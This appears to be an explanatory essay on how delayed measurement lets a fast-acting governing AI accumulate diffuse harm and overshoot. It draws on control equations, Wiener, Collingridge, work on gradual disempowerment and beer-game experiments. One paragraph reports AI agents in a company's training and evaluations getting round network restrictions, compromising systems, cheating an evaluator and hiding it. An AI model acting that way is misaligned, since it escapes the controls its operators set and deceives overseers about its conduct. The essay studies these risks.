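# Slow harms under a fast-acting governing AI: what late detection costs

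## What is the worry about a governing AI that acts faster than harm can be measured?

A governing AI is an AI system with authority to make and carry out decisions that bind a whole society. The worry is that it could put thousands of changes into force before anybody, including the AI, has data on what the first of them did. It could rewrite a tax schedule, a school curriculum or a lending rule in an afternoon, but some of the damage from such changes would be diffuse harm, meaning damage spread so thinly over people or time that no single case reveals it. Examples are a slightly higher rate of heart disease or slightly lower wages ten years after leaving school. Statisticians usually find such harm only by comparing large groups over long periods.

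No AI governs a society today, so claims about one are extrapolated from mathematical models, slower institutions or narrower machines. But the prospect is already being debated in public. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping people in charge. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will, and that he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios, which had published the original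 story, stood by it.

### The loop and its delays

Governing involves a feedback loop. The AI acts, the action changes the world, somebody measures the result, and the AI or its overseers use that measurement to correct the action. An AI can make the first step almost instant, but the whole loop goes no faster than its slowest step.

Suppose a governing AI introduces a new reading course for ten-year-olds. Test scores rise at once. The course also leaves pupils a little worse at following long texts, and as adults they earn slightly less than they otherwise would. Three delays separate the decision from its correction:

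- Latency is the time between an action and the first appearance of its harm in the world. Here it lasts until the first pupils take jobs in which the weakness costs them pay.
- Detection delay is the time between that first appearance and the point at which data distinguish the harm from chance. Wages vary for a great many reasons, and economists would need years of records before a small gap stood out.
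- Response delay is the time between detecting the harm and carrying out an effective correction, which in this case means writing a better course and retraining the teachers.

The total delay is the sum of these parts, and a faster AI shortens some more than others. It can draft a replacement course in minutes and analyse wage records the day they arrive, but it still has to wait for a ten-year-old to grow up.

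The response delay can also lengthen while everyone waits. Publishers, examiners and secondary schools start to base their work on the new course, so withdrawing it means changing their work too. This is entrenchment, in which a change becomes harder to undo because other things come to depend on it.

### Harm as rate times delay

System dynamics, the study of how quantities build up and drain away over time, distinguishes stocks from flows. A stock is an accumulated quantity, such as damage done, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. Withdrawing the reading course stops the flow of badly taught pupils but doesn't reduce the stock of pupils who have already taken it.

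If harm flows at a constant rate until somebody corrects it, the total is simply the rate multiplied by the total delay:

harm = rate × (latency + detection delay + response delay)

In an invented example, a cautious education ministry puts 100,000 pupils a year through the course, and each loses $500 in lifetime earnings, far too little to notice in any one career. The flow of harm is $50 million a year. If the latency is six years, the detection delay three and the response delay one, the total delay is ten years and the total harm is $500 million.

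| Moment | Years since the start | Pupils taught | Loss already committed | Part of that loss that has begun to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm first appears | 6 | 600,000 | $300 million | none |
| Data distinguish it from chance | 9 | 900,000 | $450 million | $150 million |
| Correction takes effect | 10 | 1,000,000 | $500 million | $200 million |

Harm is counted here from when the course of action causes it, even if it surfaces later, so the total includes harm done during the latency period. Three fifths of the loss is already unavoidable before there is anything to measure, and $300 million of the loss has yet to surface on the day the correction takes effect.

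Now suppose a governing AI speeds up the rollout by switching ten times as many schools at once, so that a million pupils a year take the course. If the delay stays at ten years, the loss is also ten times as large, at $5 billion.

The proviso about the delay matters because more pupils also mean more data, which can lead to earlier detection. The section on how long a diffuse harm takes to measure shows when that happens. Once every pupil in the country takes the course, extra speed can't expose any more of them. Speed also multiplies the benefits of a good change, which is why anyone would want it.

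The sum also leaves out overshoot and irreversible damage. A controller that keeps reacting to old information can go past a target or a safe limit because the signal to stop arrives late. Some damage can't be undone once it passes a certain point.

### Why an honest AI does not escape the problem

The reading course could cause harm even under an AI that is honest, publishes everything it knows, does not tamper with the data, and would withdraw the course on the day it learned of the harm. The AI's only fault is a small error in its values, which give test scores at age ten slightly more weight than people would on reflection. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns a different problem, systems that deceive their overseers or grab resources for their own ends.

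A small but constant bias in what the AI values can matter more than its size suggests, because it pushes many decisions the same way and the harms add up, whereas random misjudgements partly cancel over thousands of decisions. Until the harm can be measured, the AI's honesty doesn't help much, since an honest system can report only what somebody has measured. The problem exists even without deceit or falsified data, though either would delay detection further.

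### Wiener's warning about speed

The idea is older than modern AI. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that even if people could eventually understand any machine, they might do so only long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be of no use. He was disputing the belief that a man-made machine must always remain open to human interference. He gave the example of checkers programs, which could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction.

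Wiener argued that an off switch is not enough because human action depends on feedback. He compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he lacks feedback about his body's position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The flow of production adds to a stock of unsold bottles, so the loss grows with the rate of production times the delay. Wiener concluded that where an action is "so fast and irrevocable" that the data come too late, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

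A faster overseer, perhaps another AI, would be an obvious remedy if only the human overseer were slow, but it would not help with the reading course, where the delay is in the world itself. Wiener wrote that difficulties arise whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. His example was the individual scientist, who works within a process so slow that fifty years count as a day and who can contemplate only a small part of it. A governing AI would be too fast both for its overseers and for the society whose condition it is trying to measure.

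Wiener offered arguments and analogies rather than measurements, but a recent incident adds a small observation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only in a July audit. Unlike an honest AI, the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and the harm was far less diffuse than a small loss of earnings across a population. Even so, a leading AI company monitoring its own systems took about two months to understand a sign it had already seen.

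Rosenbacke and colleagues define control to require that people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action while intervention can still change the outcome. They want laboratories to publish how long they take to build a system alongside how long they take to check it. The same comparison would suit a governing AI, with the time to enact a change replacing the time to build a system.

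### Collingridge's dilemma

Twenty years after Wiener's article, David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, restated the problem of late knowledge as a dilemma about technology in general. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the best-known version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

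Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that avoiding a technology's harm requires somebody to know that the harm exists or is coming, and somebody to be able to change the technology. In Collingridge's example, anyone could have altered the car's design and use with little trouble in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see the effects, too much else had grown up around the car. Collingridge used "entrenchment" to mean this growing interdependence, in which changing one technology means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a political side of entrenchment, in which groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control.

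Collingridge also listed features that make a technology slow and expensive to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, name long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Laws and administrative software have few of these features, which favours a governing AI, since much of what it did would be easy to repeal formally. The difficulty would be in undoing the arrangements people had made that depended on those laws and software.

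He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly, does little damage and is easy to fix at low cost. Croy objects that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from petrol cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice gives no way to decide how much to spend on keeping decisions correctable. Knowing that some mistakes are certain also doesn't show that they will be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance of their effects and knowledge that comes too late. For example, people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

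Croy's point narrows the worry but does not remove it. When a governing AI adjusts a sales tax by one per cent, it can draw on a long record of earlier changes. The danger is greatest when a change has no close precedent, or when the AI makes so many familiar changes at once that nobody has seen the combination before.

Speed might make the dilemma worse. Knowledge of the car's effects and dependence on it grew together over decades, so there was at least some chance of learning in time. A governing AI could finish a rollout in days while knowledge of its effects still took years, so the period when change is easy might end before anyone had learned anything. This is an extrapolation, and it could be wrong because dependence also takes time to form. Publishers and employers do not reorganise in a week just because the law has changed.

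### Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI causes one abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which society cannot recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor, though together they change the climate.

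Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, including the work of Jay Forrester and Donella Meadows, to trace how a disturbance spreads through a network, grows as failures worsen one another, and finally pushes the whole system over a threshold. She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses reinforce each other. In one strand, people take a series of digital break-ins for isolated incidents until a pattern emerges, which is in effect a detection delay. The story is a thought experiment, and her graph of the two paths has no units on its time axis, so she offers a possible causal route to collapse but doesn't estimate how likely or how fast it would be.

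*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a concern about a different part of the loop, the part that makes corrections. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. If AI replaces the labour, both kinds of influence weaken. For instance, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say.

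Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice the harm and stop it, because the pressures in one system spill over into the others. Voters might try to protect their economic position through the state, but the companies that gain from replacing them as workers can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Familiar statistics may not reveal the harm either, since output could grow fast while people's share in economic decisions shrinks.

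In the loop's terms, Kasirzadeh describes a stock of damage that makes society more fragile, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a delay in responding that grows until no correction comes. Neither account requires a single AI with formal authority. A governing AI would be a special case in which people deliberately hand over much of the control.

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that they include feedback loops that make things worse but leave out everything in society that pushes back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained over the use of AI in 2023. The European Union, China and the United States also have different institutions and will adopt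 AI at different speeds. It therefore looks unlikely that people everywhere would lose power gradually, in the same way and with hardly any opposition.

This is a strong objection to any confident forecast of where things end up, but it has less force against the problem of delay. The textile workers knew what the looms were doing to them because the harm was quick, fell on particular trades, and had a cause they could see nearby. A former pupil who earns slightly less than she might have doesn't know she has been harmed, so she has no grievance to organise around. Resistance is a form of feedback, and resistance that responds to harm can't begin until the harm is visible. Jedlička concedes much of this, noting that some risks become apparent only once they are deeply entrenched, as with fossil fuels and climate change, and that past success at self-correction doesn't guarantee future success.

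Jedlička's main thesis is that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Jedlička could therefore reply that citizens might refuse to give an AI sweeping powers long before it had harmed anyone. The quarrel of November 2026 suggests that some would. Such opposition could limit how much authority a governing AI receives, but it would not show which of the AI's thousand changes was doing the damage.

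*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a candidate for the missing social mechanism, in which visible crises crowd out slow, hidden ones. In this account, each emergency takes money and analysts away from long-range work, until the institution can no longer do that work and lacks the resources to rebuild the ability. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people keep formal ways to contest decisions and reserve some attention for high-impact problems. These dates come from a single author's model, not from any observed institution, so they are weak predictions. But researchers could test whether crises crowd out long-range work by examining the budgets and staffing of real agencies.

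The uneven adoption that Jedlička describes can shorten these delays. If one country hands authority to an AI and a similar neighbour does not, statisticians can compare the two and spot a diffuse harm sooner. They would lose that comparison if every country adopted the same system at about the same time.

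## Why does correcting on late information lead to overshoot?

A controller that works from old data keeps correcting an error after it is gone. In a shower with long pipes, people turn the tap towards hot, feel no change, turn it further, and scald themselves a few seconds later. A governing AI that acted on old figures could make the same mistake with taxes or prices. Whether the resulting swings die away depends mainly on how late the information is and how strongly the controller reacts to it.

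### One equation for a late correction

Suppose a governing AI has to close an annual budget deficit of $100 billion by changing taxes. The deficit figures are accurate but arrive late, and the larger the deficit the AI sees, the faster it raises taxes. Let x(t) be the deficit at time t, T the total delay in years, and k the gain, which is how strongly a controller reacts to a given perceived error. The deficit then follows the rule

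x'(t) = −k x(t − T)

where x'(t) is the rate at which the deficit changes. If k is 0.5 a year and the AI sees a deficit of $100 billion, it changes taxes so that the deficit falls by $50 billion a year. Because k is a rate, it can be larger than 1. With k = 12 a year, the AI acts at a pace that would close the whole gap in a month. The equation is the same whether the figures arrive late or the new taxes take time to bring in money, because only the sum of the delays matters.

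Suppose k = 0.5, the delay is two years, and the deficit has stood at $100 billion for some time. For two years the AI sees only the old figure, so the deficit falls steadily and reaches zero at the end of the second year. The latest figures at that point still show $100 billion, so the AI keeps raising taxes, though more and more gently, until the figures show a balanced budget at the end of year four. By then the country has a surplus of $50 billion. The AI then cuts taxes, again for too long, and a deficit of about $24 billion appears in the ninth year. Each swing is about half the size of the one before, so the budget eventually settles.

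With a delay of four years and the same gain, the budget never settles. It reaches a surplus of $150 billion after six years and a deficit of about $208 billion in the fourteenth year. Each later swing is about 1.4 times as large as the one before. The AI follows the same rule in both examples, and only the age of its figures differs.

A little algebra gives the two thresholds. If the error dies away smoothly, it has the form e^(−rt) for some rate of decay r. Putting this into the equation gives

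k = r e^(−rT)

The right-hand side is largest when r = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), so the error can decay smoothly only if kT is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. For any larger value, the error crosses zero and oscillates.

The swings stop shrinking at the point where the error can oscillate at a constant size, as cos(ωt). This satisfies the equation when ω = k and ωT = π/2, so the limit is kT = π/2, or about 1.57. Below the limit the swings die away, and above it they grow. At the limit, the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so the AI pushes hardest when the error is zero.

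| Gain k (per year) | Longest delay without overshoot | Longest delay before swings stop dying away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 years | 31 years |
| 0.5 | 9 months | 3.1 years |
| 12 | 11 days | 48 days |
| 100 | 32 hours | 5.7 days |

### How delay limits useful speed

The table also shows how high the gain can be for a given delay. If the total delay is ten years, as it was for the reading course, the gain has to stay below about 0.16 a year for the swings to die away, and below about 0.04 to avoid overshoot. Faster computing would raise these limits by a ninth at most, because an AI that eliminated the course's one-year response delay would still have a total delay of nine years.

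Reacting more strongly becomes counterproductive well before the swings start to grow. In the long run, the error shrinks fastest when kT is exactly 1/e, falling by about 63 per cent in each period of length T. At kT = 1, the error reaches zero sooner, but the swings that follow shrink by only about 27 per cent per period. Over the long run, a controller of this kind with a ten-year delay can therefore remove at most about 63 per cent of an error per decade. It could do better if it could reliably predict the present from old data, as discussed in the section on foresight.

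So far the error has stayed put until somebody corrected it. Some problems get worse by themselves, as when a government borrows to pay the interest on its debt. If the error grows at a rate a, the equation becomes

x'(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − T)

The gain k now has a lower limit as well as an upper one. If k is smaller than a, the error grows faster than the controller removes it, even when the data arrive without delay. Åström (1976), in *Limitations of System Performance Due to Time Delays, Instability and Non-minimum-phase Characteristics*, treated delay and this kind of instability together as limits on what a control system can achieve.

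As the delay lengthens, the upper limit on the gain falls towards the lower limit. An error that grows by 10 per cent a year doubles in about seven years. With a delay of four years, any gain between 0.10 and 0.33 will bring it under control. With a delay of eight years, the gain has to be between 0.10 and 0.14, and at ten years no gain works. In general, the delay has to be shorter than 1/a, where a is the growth rate, or about 1.4 times the error's doubling time. A controller that also reacts to the trend can tolerate a longer delay, but it depends on estimating the trend correctly.

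Slowing down is therefore not always safer. A governing AI with late data could correct a stable problem gently, but if the problem feeds on itself, the AI's response might be too slow to stop the growth and still too hasty given the delay. In that case, only a shorter delay or slower growth of the problem would help.

### Harm that nobody is measuring

The AI reacts late to the deficit figures, so the budget can swing back and forth. The loss from the reading course builds up in a straight line instead, because nobody measures the pupils' lost earnings for the first nine years and the AI doesn't react to them.

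Lowering the gain reduces the budget's swings but doesn't help the pupils, because a controller can't respond to an error it hasn't detected. Their loss would be smaller if fewer pupils took the course each year or if the harm were detected earlier. Both problems can involve overshoot, but the budget comes back after passing its target, while the unmeasured loss keeps growing past whatever limit people would have set.

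The two can also happen at once. Test scores arrive every year, so an AI could steer them smoothly, with a small kT and no visible swings, while the loss of earnings grew undetected. Steady indicators are evidence that the AI is controlling those indicators well, but not much evidence about anything else.

Once economists detect the loss, the AI can try to correct it, but the effects are still measured after a long delay, so oscillation becomes possible. The AI might fill the timetable with long texts in every school at once. If this harmed some other skill that affects pay, it would take years for wages to show that the correction had gone too far. Discovering a diffuse harm makes a strong reaction tempting but doesn't shorten the delay.

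### When the governed react too

The budget equation leaves out that people change their behaviour in response to what a government does. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a regulator who sees the population late while the population adapts to the regulator. People in this model choose between conforming and behaving in a "radical" way, which pays better but risks punishment. The regulator sets the risk according to how many radicals there were some time ago. The share of radicals, x, follows the equation

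x'(t) = x(t) (1 − x(t)) [a − C p(x(t − T))]

Here a is the advantage of radical behaviour, C the cost of being punished, and p the probability of punishment, which rises along an S-shaped curve as the regulator sees more radicals. The two forces balance at a share x* where the expected punishment exactly cancels the advantage. Close to that balance, a small deviation u follows

u'(t) = −b u(t − T), with b = C x* (1 − x*) p'(x*)

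This is the budget equation again, with b as the gain. The balance becomes unstable when the delay exceeds π/(2b), which Itkin calls the critical delay. A steeper punishment curve makes b larger, so the critical delay is shorter for a regulator who switches abruptly from tolerance to punishment than for one who tightens gradually. With Itkin's illustrative numbers, the critical delay is about 0.47 units of time, but by the 1/e rule the share of radicals would start to overshoot at a delay of about 0.11 units.

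Itkin also proved that past the critical delay the swings settle into a cycle of limited size. They can grow forever in the budget equation only because it is linear, meaning the response is always proportional to the error. In Itkin's model, the share of radicals must stay between zero and one, and the risk of punishment has a ceiling.

Itkin then tested the idea in a simulation of 240 agents in six loosely connected communities of 40. At each of 500 steps, an agent behaved loyally, moderately or radically, and the regulator punished according to an alarm signal that could be up to 20 steps old. Agents with a fixed policy chose at random with constant probabilities and ignored the alarm. Reactive agents followed a simple threshold rule and had no memory. Learning agents kept a running estimate of how rewarding each kind of behaviour had been, taking punishments into account. Itkin ran every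 combination of agent and delay 50 times and counted the "runaway" runs.

| Delay (steps) | Fixed policy | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The 66 per cent for learning agents is a failure rate, which is easy to miss because Itkin's abstract gives it right after describing these agents as "only partially resilient". In 33 of the 50 runs with the longest delay, radicals made up more than 40 per cent of the population at some point in the second half of the run. Crossing that threshold doesn't mean that society collapsed. In the runs that Itkin classed as runaway, the average share of radicals over the second half never exceeded 30 per cent. One run in ten also crossed the threshold with no delay, so delay accounts for about 56 of the 66 percentage points. The 95 per cent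 confidence interval for the 66 per cent figure runs from 52 to 78 per cent.

Agents with a fixed policy never crossed the line at any delay, so delay causes these swings only when agents change their behaviour in response to the old signal. Reactive agents turned radical whenever the alarm was low, and punishment reached them only after many others had done the same. Learning agents turned radical less readily because they remembered earlier punishments. The regulator did not cause the stability of the fixed-policy agents, since punishment didn't change their behaviour.

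Real populations probably contain all three types. A trading firm that adjusts to enforcement within the hour resembles a reactive agent, while people's eating habits hardly respond to policy from one month to the next. Nobody has tested this extrapolation, but if the comparison holds, a governing AI working on late data would be more likely to cause cycles in financial markets than in diets.

Abrupt responses made things worse in the simulation, as the equation predicts. At a delay of 15 steps, runaway runs among learning agents rose from 16 per cent with the gentlest punishment curve to 64 per cent with the steepest. Itkin also tested a regulator that learned, using the same delayed data as the simple one. This is the closest the study comes to a governing AI. Runaway runs fell from 32 to 20 per cent, but runs with smaller oscillations rose from 32 to 40 per cent. With only 50 runs, the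 improvement could be due to chance.

The percentages depend heavily on the threshold Itkin chose. At a delay of 20, reactive agents crossed a threshold of 30 per cent radicals in every run, but a threshold of 50 per cent in only 64 per cent of runs. The three types ranked in the same order at every threshold Itkin tried, and on a more densely connected network. But Itkin also cites 2012 work by Iijima on a class of models in which the balance stays stable however long the delay.

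### Experiments with people

Psychologists and management researchers have tested how people control systems with delays since the 1960s. The best-known test is the beer distribution game, a board game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above, and an order takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. The team tries to keep its total cost low, with a weekly charge of 50 cents for each case in stock and a dollar for each case owed to a customer. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

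*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published in *Management Science* in 1989) analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students, managers and senior executives. Public demand rose from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week, then stayed constant. The teams' orders and stocks still swung in large waves, with an average period of 21 weeks. Orders at the factory peaked at 32 cases a week on average, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. Backlogs peaked at 35 cases on average, and stocks peaked at 40 a few weeks later. The teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings that used only the information the players had.

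Sterman collected 48 games and dropped most of them because of bookkeeping errors. The teams with the largest swings made slightly more of these errors, so the 11 remaining games probably understate how badly people do.

To find out what went wrong, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders. Under this rule, a player orders enough to meet expected demand, plus a fraction of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. It also accounts for the supply line, the beer a player has ordered but not yet received. Sterman compared ignoring the supply line to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because you are still hungry. On average, players took only 34 per cent of the supply line into account, and only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds of it.

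One of the factory managers ignored the supply line completely and each week ordered about two thirds of the beer that seemed to be missing. This manager's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory ended up with 69 cases that nobody wanted. Another manager faced even larger swings in demand from the distributor but counted every case on order, and that factory's orders varied less than the distributor's did.

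In Sterman's simulations, costs were lowest when the player counted the whole supply line and closed the whole gap every week. A high gain was therefore safe for a player who kept track of what was already on its way. This counts in favour of a governing AI, which could keep a perfect record of every action that had not yet taken effect. But such a record can list only effects that somebody expects, so it would omit the reading course's effect on wages.

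Few players blamed themselves. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch consumer demand, and most drew large waves, although it had risen once and then stayed flat. They thought they would have done well with better forecasts. The overseers of a governing AI could likewise mistake the effects of its own corrections for outside disturbances, and ask it to react faster to them.

Similar waves occur in real industries. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, compared American factory output at two stages of production between 1950 and 2013. Annualised monthly growth had a standard deviation of 11.7 per cent for consumer goods and 17.6 per cent for the materials that go into them. Some economists attribute the waves to rational responses to shortages and incentives, such as a shop ordering more than it needs because it expects the supplier to ration deliveries. Sterman argues that delays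 and stocks are enough to amplify a change in demand, but that oscillation comes from the way people make decisions and isn't inevitable.

Evidence on the length of the delay is more mixed. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) asked students at the same institute to adjust production to changing sales over 30 rounds. Their production also affected later sales, and Diehl varied the strength and delay of this side effect. People did worse when the side effect was stronger, but a delay of two or four rounds made no measurable difference. However, only nine people finished the experiment, and Diehl told them the strength and delay before each trial. The task also differed from the beer game, because the side effect was delayed rather than the correction itself. In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) later found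 that delays do make people's decisions worse.

*The Tragedy of Overshoots* (Moxnes, 2012) compares overshoot in fishing, herding and drinking to filling a glass through a funnel. Somebody who watches only the glass and closes the tap when it is full will spill whatever is still in the funnel. The faster the water flows in, the more the funnel holds when the tap closes, so the spill grows with speed and delay, much as the harm from the reading course did. In one experiment Moxnes describes, secondary school pupils used a drinking simulator to try to reach a set blood alcohol level. They overshot it by 86 per cent on average, because alcohol in the stomach takes time to reach the blood.

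In Moxnes's *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fishing industry, each managed a simulated fish stock with exclusive rights to it. On average, they built up 60 per cent too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. Most people explain overfishing by competition, since any fish one boat leaves can be caught by another, but these participants had no competitors. When they should have stopped buying boats, profits were high and rising, while information about the growth of the fish was uncertain. In Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, people set reindeer quotas for a district where the animals had already eaten most of the lichen, and all of them allowed too many reindeer.

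Moxnes's fishing managers illustrate the worry about a governing AI better than Sterman's brewers do, because they had no rivals and good reason to protect the fish. They overshot because the figures they could easily read kept improving after the stock had begun to suffer.

### Do AI agents overshoot less?

In 2026 two groups of researchers had language models play the beer game. The newer models usually did better than people but still amplified changes in demand.

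In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) compared several models with more than 100 students from the Georgia Institute of Technology who had played under the same conditions. Older models such as GPT-4o mini had roughly twice the students' costs. Without special help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 per cent lower than the students' and those of the small open model Qwen-3 4B were 77 per cent lower. Better instructions, shared data and spending limits brought the saving to as much as 80 per cent.

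Costs varied widely between games, even though demand was identical in each. Over 30 games, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in the worst game. The standard deviation was 45 per cent of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 26 per cent for Qwen-3 4B. A company can average the results of 30 simulated seasons, but a society would live through only one run, which could be much worse than the average.

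Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, used models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, including GPT-5, and told them how demand would vary. The variance of orders still rose by 74 to 82 per cent along the supply chain. It rose about as much for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, as for simpler ones.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the models' orders were far less erratic than those of people in earlier studies, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. The average variance of orders was between 29 and 58 for the models, against 1,148 and 8,434 in two groups of human players. A few extreme human teams account for most of that difference. The median variances, which those teams barely affect, were 12 and 14 for the reasoning models, 19 and 23 for the simpler models, and 20 and 31 for the human groups. The models' main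 advantage was therefore in avoiding extremely erratic ordering, and only the reasoning models were clearly steadier than a typical human team.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a much cruder program, a fixed formula that sets orders from recent demand and subtracts the shipments already on their way, and found no significant amplification. Two systems that had learned to play by trial and error, each rewarded for the profit at its own stage of the chain, did amplify demand. As with Sterman's factory managers, the ordering rule mattered more than the player's sophistication.

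Both studies found that more advanced models did better than simpler ones, at least in cost, and more capable models than the ones they tested were available by the end of 2026, so further progress on the game is likely. But every cost in the beer game appears on the score sheet within weeks, so a good score is evidence about measured errors with short, known delays, not about diffuse harm.

Long and colleagues also traced how the differences between games arose. Retailers ordered almost the same amounts in every game. Orders varied more between games for wholesalers, and most for distributors and factories. This variation grew over the weeks because each small difference in orders changed the stocks and backlogs that the agents faced later. Something similar might happen in a government that gave each ministry its own AI agent, if each agent based its decisions on another's output, although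 a four-stage beer supply chain is weak evidence for that.

A hard limit on each agent's spending cut total costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, mainly by stopping panic orders when stocks ran out. Further training on the cost of the whole chain improved reliability most. Asking the model for each order 10 or even 100 times and using the most common answer did not make the games vary any less. The researchers concluded that the model had no stable policy to begin with, and that it tended to overreact to backlogs and neglect beer already on order. If a governing AI consisted of many copies of one model, the copies could share such a tendency, and a majority vote among them would not remove it.

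## How long does it take before a diffuse harm can be measured?

A harm that worsens by one per cent a decade can take almost forty years to stand out from normal variation in monthly data, and one that worsens by five per cent a decade takes about thirteen. These figures leave out any latency. The wait depends mainly on the size of the harm compared with the noise in the data, and on how many false alarms people will accept.

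### Detecting a slow trend

Suppose a governing AI approves a food additive that slowly damages people's hearts, and a monthly index of heart health starts to slip. The index also moves for other reasons, such as heatwaves and flu. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the number of years, n, that it takes to detect a steady trend in data of this kind:

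n = [(3.3 s / w) × √((1 + f) / (1 − f))]^(2/3)

Here s is the noise, the standard deviation of the monthly figures around the trend, and w is the size of the trend per year. The autocorrelation, f, measures how closely one month's noise resembles the previous month's, from 0 for no resemblance to nearly 1 for a very close one. Weatherhead and colleagues wrote for scientists who monitor the atmosphere, but the formula applies to any steady trend with noise of this type.

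The power of two thirds comes from how a longer record improves the estimate of the trend. More readings average out more of the noise, and the trend has had longer to move the index away from its starting level. Together, these effects make the standard error (the typical size of the mistake in the estimate) proportional to 1/n^(3/2), so solving for n gives a power of two thirds. The 3.3 reflects how sure the analysts want to be. They accept a trend as real when their estimate is more than two standard errors from zero, and a true trend has to be about 3.3 standard errors in size to pass that test nine times out of ten.

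| Noise | Autocorrelation | Years to detect a 5% per decade trend | Years to detect a 1% per decade trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 7.9 | 23.4 |
| 4% | 0 | 8.9 | 25.9 |
| 4% | 0.5 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 17.8 | 53.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 23.4 | 68.7 |

With 4 per cent noise and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the faster decline takes 12.6 years to detect and the slower one takes 37.2. By then, the index has fallen by about 6.3 per cent in the faster decline and 3.7 per cent in the slower one. Autocorrelation lengthens the wait because a hard winter can push the index down for several months in a row, which looks like the start of a decline.

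Planners also have to estimate the autocorrelation before they can predict the wait. In one example from Weatherhead and colleagues, two years of ozone readings gave an expected wait of about 14 years, with a plausible range of 9 to 20.

Sudden jumps in the data also delay detection. If a statistics office changes how it compiles an index halfway through, analysts have to estimate the size of the jump as well as the trend, which adds roughly 50 per cent to the wait. If they ignore the jump, they may mistake it for a trend or miss a real one. Running the old and new methods side by side for a while solves most of the problem. A governing AI that kept reforming hospitals, diets and record-keeping would probably cause many jumps in the same index, and each would make a slow decline harder to see.

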